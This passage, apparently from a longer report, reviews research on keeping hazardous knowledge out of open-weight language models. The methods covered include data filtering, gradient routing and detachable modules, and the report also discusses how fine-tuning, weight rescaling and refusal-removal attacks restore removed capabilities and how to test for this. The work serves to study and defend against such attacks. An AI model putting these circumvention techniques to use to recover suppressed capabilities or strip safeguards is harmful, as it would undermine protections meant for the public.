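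The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on WMDP questions and the unfiltered one 33.7. Guessing would score 25, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, prose and programming showed no significant drop, and the results in mathematics were noisy. The reduction in WMDP score was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the questions covered more subjects and neither of Anthropic's models scored far above chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

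A filter is hard to judge before training a model on its output, as Chen and colleagues found when they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check after the small classifier. Claude had done best on the test documents, but the model trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. A language model had written the test documents, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these documents did not resemble real training data closely enough.

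Other companies say they filter too. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. Someone who downloads a filtered model therefore has to rely on a vague description or run their own tests.

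Filtering also depends on being able to separate the hazardous material from everything else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Suppression during pretraining

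Filtering tokens instead of whole documents can be more precise, because it removes a page's hazardous passages and keeps the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. With the filter, training a model with 1.8 billion weights to the same level in medicine took 7,000 times as much computing. The filter worked better in larger models.

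*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the filtered-out documents in training instead of discarding them. It also targets medical knowledge, in models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

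Zhang and colleagues had shown that gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. Here, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps, and Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it keeps rebuilding the useful predictions while the suppression steps work against the medical ones. Training software sets the size of each step partly from running averages of earlier gradients, and the researchers kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When they shared the averages instead, the model became drastically worse at predicting biology papers, and nearly all of the additional damage to its medical predictions disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

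To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for the largest models:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
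| Filtering documents with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. General prediction error hardly changed. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, so the model still gets worse at subjects near the target.

The resistance is small in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack in *Deep Ignorance*. It would be a mistake to apply the twentyfold gain over filtering to that 305 million, because the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical papers partly means picking up their style and vocabulary, which a model can do quickly,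 while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. On questions about medicine, DETER's lead over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting and acknowledge that the trend may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

### A model with two weights

All these studies count the steps or tokens an attacker needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proved that the absence of hazardous information does not on its own guarantee that this number will be large.

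The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output is f = ab. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves the output the same but changes how fast the model learns.

Suppose the output is 1 and an attacker wants it to be 2. The attacker fine-tunes the model to reduce the loss ½(ab − 2)². The slope of this loss is (ab − 2)b for the weight a, and (ab − 2)a for the weight b, so the step that each weight takes depends on the size of the other. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step does the following:

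| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| a and b before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Change in a | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Change in b | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| a and b after the step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Output after the step | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |

The rescaled model reaches its target in one step, while the original covers only 2 per cent of the distance. For a small step, the change in output is roughly proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the original weights and about 100 after rescaling.

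Now suppose an auditor measures how much information a model's weights contain about some hazardous data, and on that basis alone guarantees that an attacker will need at least B steps. Rescaling is reversible, so it neither adds information nor removes any. The auditor must therefore give every rescaled version the same guarantee, and it can be no better than the result for the fastest one:

$$B\le\inf_{\alpha}\ \tau(\theta_\alpha)$$

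Here θ_α is the weights after rescaling by α, τ is the number of steps the attack then takes, and inf means the lowest value over all α.

This matters because the fastest version can be fast, as an example from Rosati and colleagues shows. A model multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight a, and the right answer is x. When a is 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. One step of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A guarantee based only on information would have to cover this model too, so the minimum number of steps it guarantees could never be more than one.

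The theorem is about how fast a model can learn what an attacker teaches it. It does not imply that a filtered model still contains the missing facts. If a clinic has deleted the birthdays from a file, someone needs a list of the birthdays to type them back in, and how long that takes has little to do with how thoroughly the clinic deleted them. Rosati and colleagues say that removing information can still be useful, and that a guarantee would need further assumptions about how the attack proceeds.

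### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Real language models contain pairs of weights that behave like a and b. A model calculates its attention to an earlier token by multiplying two sets of numbers, a query computed for the current token and a key computed for the earlier one. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves these products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. This takes a single pass over the weights and requires no data or training.

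Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues published, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept another 100 for testing. The figures are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60 per cent on training questions |
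|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would have predicted. When rescaled with α at 8, it reached 69.3 per cent on the training questions, slightly more than the unfiltered model's 68.9. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model without rescaling, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous papers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once rescaling is taken into account.

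The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The attack had shown the model the answers to the training questions, so the held-out questions are a better test of what it knows. On those, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model behind at 54.0 per cent against 60.0. The remaining difference is six questions out of 100, and it may be due to chance, since the filtered model's score had a standard deviation of 5 points across the three runs. Some of the improvement may also come from better test technique, because the researchers had not removed the questions that models can answer without knowing the subject.

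The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model, even though their own theorem implies comparing the fastest version of each. With α at 8, the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again. They also used the same learning rate throughout. In the two-weight example, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.4 would take the original model's output from 1 to 1.96 in one step, without any rescaling. The filtered model's apparent resistance, and the benefit of rescaling it, may therefore come partly from a learning rate that did not suit the original weights.

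Finally, Rosati and colleagues' attack used 293 steps on quiz questions, which is very different from 10,000 steps on scientific papers. They did not repeat the longer attack, so their experiment cannot show how much sooner it would have succeeded with rescaled weights.

The experiment casts more doubt on step counts as a measure of resistance. A developer could make an unfiltered model look resistant by rescaling it, deliberately or by accident, and a tester who attacked only the published weights might not notice. Step counts can also mislead for unlearned models. In a small model that Rosati and colleagues had made to unlearn certain news topics, rescaling cut the attack from 280 steps to 25, although they ran this comparison only once. Anyone who tests a filtered or unlearned model should therefore try several rescalings and learning rates before reporting how many steps the attack took.

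O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism. O'Brien had already written online that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety", and had worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models became more capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which appeared a month after Rosati and colleagues' paper, still ranks filtering among the strongest defences for open-weight models and recommends combining it with others.

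### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers have already released biological models trained without certain viral data. Evo 2, for example, learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. Its training data contained about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this omission made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks. Maiwald and colleagues cite a second case, ESM3-open, whose developers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

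Biological databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the developers could select data by label instead of guessing from keywords. This makes their approach closer to leaving a question off a form than any filtering of web pages can be.

Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) improved some of Evo 2's concerning capabilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes of the kind its developers had excluded from the training data. Black and colleagues could not determine how much of the lost capability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

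Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison for protein models, training models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers measured how well the models predict proteins, and do not claim to know how that relates to anyone's ability to cause harm.

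The protein models were easy to restore partly because most of the missing sequences are in public databases. The risk with microdata also depends on what else is public. O'Brien and colleagues' attack needed a specialist collection of papers, which might be harder for an attacker to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their results give some support for controlling the data. When they left out only some viral families, the models did worse mainly on those families, which suggests that a model cannot easily make up for missing sequences by learning from related ones.

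## Training a model with detachable modules

Data filtering gives a developer one model with a fixed set of capabilities. If a vaccine laboratory should have a model with advanced virology knowledge and the public should not, the developer has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for the largest ones. A statistical agency can meet a similar need with a single survey. It can give each respondent a code, store the names and addresses under those codes in a locked file, and share the rest of the answers. Staff with permission can rejoin the two files.

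A developer who wants hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model has to put it there during training, whereas names in a dataset already have their own columns.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a number called a mask. In its simplest form, one training step changes a weight w as follows:

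$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,m\,g$$

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and m is the mask, which the developer sets for each combination of text and weight. The text updates the weight as usual if m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if m is 0.

Suppose a model has one core weight and one module weight, and its output is their sum. The correct output for virology text is 2, the loss is ½(output − 2)², and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on virology text until the output is right gives these results:

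| | Without routing | With routing (m = 0 for the core) |
|---|---|---|
| Core and module at the start | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| After one step | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| At the end of training | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Output with the module | 2 | 2 |
| Output after deleting the module | 1.5 | 1 |

Without routing, half of what the model learned stays in the core. With routing, deleting the module returns the output to where it started.

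The example also suggests that the core can avoid learning from hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Once the module weight has reached 1, the output for an unlabelled virology paper is already correct, so the gradient is zero and the core doesn't change. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They saw signs of it when they routed the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. Related words that they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position.

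Researchers routed children's stories about trees and woods to extra neurons (simple units that make up much of each layer) in a model with 28 million weights, then deleted those neurons. When only some of the tree stories were labeled, this removed more of the model's ability with such stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the tree stories were labeled, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining.

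A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the neurons at first increased the model's prediction error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology papers (by 1.69). After a brief repair on web text and an attack with two of the hazardous papers, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology papers, so the removal was selective in the end, but modest.

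Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method by masking the changes to the weights directly, as in the example above. The earlier version blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also disturbed the weights that were supposed to learn. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, routed the biology articles to a small set of weights, and then deleted those weights. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of biology text. That matched a model trained on strictly filtered data, with medicine, chemistry and environmental science also removed, whereas a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The new method required about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance.

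They also measured how much the rest of the model learns from unlabelled text. In a bilingual model with 64 million weights, they routed Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1 million tokens of it. This effect was smaller in larger models, though all the models tested were tiny.

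### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this work to several hazardous subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came out of a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Before training starts, GRAM adds a small group of neurons for each subject beside the main group in every layer. In the main experiment, each added group was a tenth as wide as the main one. The layer adds up the outputs of all the groups that are switched on:

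$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E₁ is the main group, the other E's are the added groups, and mᵢ is 1 if subject i is on and 0 if it is off. A subject's module is its groups in all the layers, and the core is everything outside the modules.

The label on each batch of training text determines what is on and what learns:

| Training text | Switched on | Weights that learn |
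|---|---|---|
| General, four batches in five | core | core |
| General, one batch in five | core and a random module | core and that module |
| Virology, half of the batches | core and virology module | virology module |
| Virology, the other half | core and virology module | core and virology module |
| Unlabelled | core and all modules | core and all modules |

The proportions are averages because the software chooses at random. The second row is included so that the model works with or without its modules. When the researchers never switched on a module for general text, the model later predicted such text less well whenever a module was on. When they always switched one on, the model got worse without the modules because it had come to depend on them.

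The fourth row means that the core also learns from about half of the hazardous batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the core as frozen during training on virology. Letting the core learn from these batches improves general performance but weakens the removal.

A model can still write fluently with a module switched off. In a small test on children's stories, the researchers gave a model an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. Samuel found a small, glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

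### Comparison with filtered models

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

They scored the models by compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A model with a ratio of 1 predicts text as well as the ordinary model, and one with a ratio of 0.5 does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The ratio can make a removal sound more complete than it is, because models improve more slowly as training continues. If each doubling of training reduced the prediction error by 7 per cent, for example, a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have an error only about 7.5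 per cent higher than the ordinary model's.

The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each combination of subjects. The second started with one filtered model and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. The scores are averages over five versions, one with none of the subjects and four with one subject each.

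| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering with LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed the subjects about as well as filtering and resisted fine-tuning almost as well, using a fifth of the computing. MaxEnt looked best before the fine-tuning attack but was by far the worst afterwards. Like GRAM, the LoRA method needed only one model's worth of computing, and it did slightly better than GRAM on both measures of removal. If a developer has reliable labels and wants to sell one specialised version, these results give little reason to prefer GRAM.

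GRAM's advantage was in combining subjects. Turning its four modules on or off gives 16 versions of one model, whereas filtering would require training 16 models. With all its modules on, GRAM scored 0.95 on virology and 0.90 on general text, while LoRA with all its adapters on scored 0.78 and 0.76.

The scores behind these averages vary widely by subject. Roland and colleagues report that with only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp but 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The LoRA version scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although its core had never trained on the cybersecurity papers. Most of the remaining capability must therefore have come from the general text and code. An agency that stores names separately has a similar problem if the file it shares still contains postcodes and ages, which can help identify people.

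The researchers then repeated the test at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. These are some of the compute ratios for the removed subjects:

| Weights in the model | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
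| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Larger models appear to recover less, but the attack always used the same half a million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of the text the smallest model had seen on a subject and about 0.2 per cent for the largest, so the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. The attack O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models was nearly 600 times larger. Roland and colleagues say that their own attack represents a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more data or computing. They also note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The results for 5 billion weights come from single runs.

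### Hazardous text without labels

A developer who filters the web will miss some hazardous pages. To simulate this, Roland and colleagues deleted half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general. For GRAM, they trained on it with every module turned on, hoping that the right module would absorb most of the hazardous material.

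GRAM worked much better than filtering at first. With all the modules off, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the other two methods scored 0.85. After a fine-tuning attack, GRAM's score rose to 0.76 and filtering's stayed at 0.85, which eliminated nearly two thirds of GRAM's advantage over filtering.

The researchers also deleted labels at random. Real filters make systematic mistakes, such as missing a page that describes a hazardous technique in unfamiliar vocabulary. A module trained on labelled virology papers might not absorb that page. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future research.

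### Deleting the module before release

Switching a module off may be enough when the model runs on a company's own computers, because users can't switch it back on, but it isn't enough when people can download the model. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, performance on virology rose smoothly to about 0.98, while general performance stayed the same. Anyone who had the weights could do this without data or training, so the developer has to delete the module's weights from the public file.

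The developer must also guard the deleted module. Each module in the 800-million-weight model has 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the public and private versions share the same core, a thief could publish the module, and anyone could then attach it to their downloaded copy. The agency must guard its file of names for a similar reason, since someone who steals it could put names to every copy of the shared data.

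The difference between switching off and deleting matters even more for a similar method that Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan describe in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. To make the model forget an article, they replaced its selected neurons with those of the most similar article. This changes no weights, so it would not protect a public copy. They point out that a developer could permanently set the article's selected neurons to zero, but other articles use the same neurons. If the selections are independent, deleting about 55 articles this way would zero half the pool. A developer who wanted to remove a whole field would do better to treat it as one source from the start, as Ghosal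 and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books.

### From experiment to product

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and all the scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a hazardous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cyber skills are a particular concern because GLM-5.3 gained its own in later training, and a module built during pretraining might not have captured them.

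A developer with a finished model would have to train it again to use GRAM. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes to avoid this by adding removable modules to a pretrained model and moving the hazardous knowledge into them. Like unlearning, this requires removing the knowledge from the original weights, which has usually been the hard part.

A commenter on Roland and colleagues' summary of their work on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM will still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone argued in reply that it will, and that the same question applies to data filtering. They reasoned that a model without knowledge of virology would first have to read a huge amount about it, which takes computing power, and that the developer of a closed model could notice this and intervene.

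Nobody can intervene in this way with an open-weight model, so only the argument about cost applies. But one person who bears that cost can share the result. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to hazardous information in the prompt.

Anthropic has nevertheless mentioned this research in the debate over open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but was concerned that people might use the dangerous ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

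Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wrote that there "may be promising methods" for making open-weight models safer, and gave the work on modular training as an example. This is a cautious endorsement, since he did not say that deleting a module would make a model safe to release, and he wanted testing to determine whether developers can reduce the risk. His company helped to produce the research and sells closed models.

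## Testing whether the capability can be recovered

Before publishing a de-identified file, an organisation can have someone try to identify the people in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this the motivated intruder test and explains it in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. A developer or an outside reviewer can test an altered model in much the same way, by trying to restore the removed capability.

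### The motivated intruder

The ICO tells organisations to imagine an intruder who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries, public documents and AI chatbots, and will ask people who know more. Its examples include investigative journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. For valuable data, such as financial records, the organisation should also consider people with specialist equipment who are willing to break the law. It can disregard hypothetical attacks and lucky guesses. The test is whether identification is reasonably likely, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available.

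A test for models needs the same elements:

| | De-identified file | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A competent person with a motive | The most capable person likely to share the result |
| Resources | Public records, online searches, personal enquiries | The weights, a stated attack budget, outside documents |
| Success | Naming someone with reasonable certainty | Exceeding the developer's threshold for the hazardous task, with general ability intact |
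| Tester | Staff, outside specialists or both | Staff, outside specialists or both |

The attacker in the right-hand column is stronger because one person who restores a capability can publish the weights for everyone else. The ICO recommends considering outside testers because they may know techniques that the organisation has overlooked. The history of TAR, the defence that simulates attacks during training, supports this advice. Its developers did not learn that their software had been reusing the same data orders until another group shuffled the data and broke the defence.

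It makes sense to start with attacks that require few resources. The tester can ask the model questions in several formats, then fine-tune it within a stated budget, and finally give it outside documents, with and without the fine-tuning.

### Asking in several formats

The tester should question the model in the form in which the developer will release it, since rounding the weights can undo an edit. Scores also depend on the format of the questions. Models that refused every direct question about geography still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly, and the first public TAR model scored about 20 points higher on WMDP-Bio when the questions were in a chat format. A high score in any one format is a warning that the capability may remain, even if the average across formats is low.

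A test can suggest that a model has recovered a capability when it hasn't. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by optimising changes to the models' internal activations. This was surprisingly effective when the prompt included all four answers to a question, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect that the attack improved performance on multiple-choice questions in general. If the capability seems to return in only one question format, the tester should have the model write out its answers and have a specialist read them.

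Another attack that takes little effort is to put some solved questions in the prompt before the new one. O'Brien and colleagues used 16. Their filtered models resisted the attack better than the unfiltered model did, but less well than models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Models with both defences were robust to it.

But a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, for instance, allows roughly 10¹⁰² such prompts, while common estimates of the number of particles are around 10⁸⁰. A test that uses only prompts can therefore miss answers much worse than the ones it finds.

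### Changing the weights

Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect, and Che and colleagues recommend applying the same principle to testing language models. This means letting the tester change the model's weights or activations, even if ordinary users can only type prompts.

They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B and saved eight copies of each altered model at different stages of the process. With a TAR model that its developers had published, this made 65 models. They tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. These are some of the WMDP-Bio scores, where guessing would give 25:

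| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The best prompt attack on circuit breaking added two points, while tampering added 40. A tester who used only prompts would therefore have concluded that circuit breaking had removed almost all of the capability. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step added more than 25 points. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but it scored only 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the intact model.

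On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and the figure fell to 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually doesn't underestimate what someone could achieve with prompts, which makes it useful for testing closed models too. Prompt attacks are still needed because they sometimes do better. The evidence is narrow because all 65 models derive from one Llama model, and most are successive copies from the same few training runs.

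Developers have not always used fine-tuning to test models that anyone can download, though it may seem an obvious choice. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention any tampering, such as fine-tuning, in its published accounts of its attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their release.

The tester also needs to try more than one kind of tampering. Proud and Fram trained three copies of Qwen3-8B to keep refusing after an attacker removes the internal direction that produces refusals. Under that attack, these models still refused at least 88.8 per cent of questions on the target topic, while three models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning brought the refusal rate of all six models down to 20 per cent or less, so the extra training had protected the models only against the attack it was designed to resist.

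### Measuring during the attack

Most researchers measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also measure it every 100 steps during the attack. They argue that a model that holds out for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

At each check, they multiply the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its average score on general tests, and they combine these products into one number for the whole attack. Suppose two models each have a general score that stays at 0.6 and an error rate that drops from 0.7 to 0.35 when the defence fails. The product then falls from 0.42 to 0.21. Over 500 steps, it averages 0.38 for the model whose defence fails at step 400 and 0.23 for the one whose defence fails at step 50.

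The results show why a tester should keep the separate measurements. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, had the highest combined score, 0.358. The TAR model had the lowest, 0.145. Its error rate on hazardous biology averaged 91.7 per cent, whereas random guessing would be wrong only about 75 per cent of the time, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers, which the combined score counts as safety. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama model. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

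### OpenAI's attack on its own model

An attack of 16 steps is very small. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI investigated what an attacker with far more money could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Removing only the refusals was easy, and the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities.

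The researchers wanted to know the highest level an attacker might reach, so they compared the result with other models, mainly o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the additional training raised many scores, but the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

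In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model still performed below o3 in hacking competitions, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the model's mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

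Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. After the additional training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though often by small margins. The researchers had not given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

Other limitations could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. The researchers had relatively little training data and gave the model only simple tools. They also did not train it on the documents about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Training on the removed material would be one of the most informative attacks to try on an altered model.

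Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology in gpt-oss's training data but not in o4-mini's. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data had no clear effect. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by adding such data back. A filter that removes nearly every document on a subject could have a very different effect.

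These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model. OpenAI also based the decision partly on what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases justified this way could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level. The comparisons are also out of date, since a year later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits without human help.

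### What an attack budget means in money

A test result means little without the attack's budget, which is easier to compare with a real attacker's resources in dollars than in steps. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, ran for about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 AI processors, or about 34 processor-hours.

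Rental prices for NVIDIA's H200 processor vary by a factor of three. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists the company's July rate. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives another rate and the higher ones that the largest cloud companies charge. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives Amazon's rate for processors reserved in advance.

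| Provider | Dollars per processor-hour | Cost of 34 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 3.49 | $119 |
| Jarvislabs | 4.59 | $156 |
| Amazon, reserved | 5.97 | $203 |
| Largest clouds, on demand | about 10.60 | about $360 |

Amazon lists this rate for machines with eight H200s. Someone who rented one for 17 hours and used only two of its processors would pay $812.

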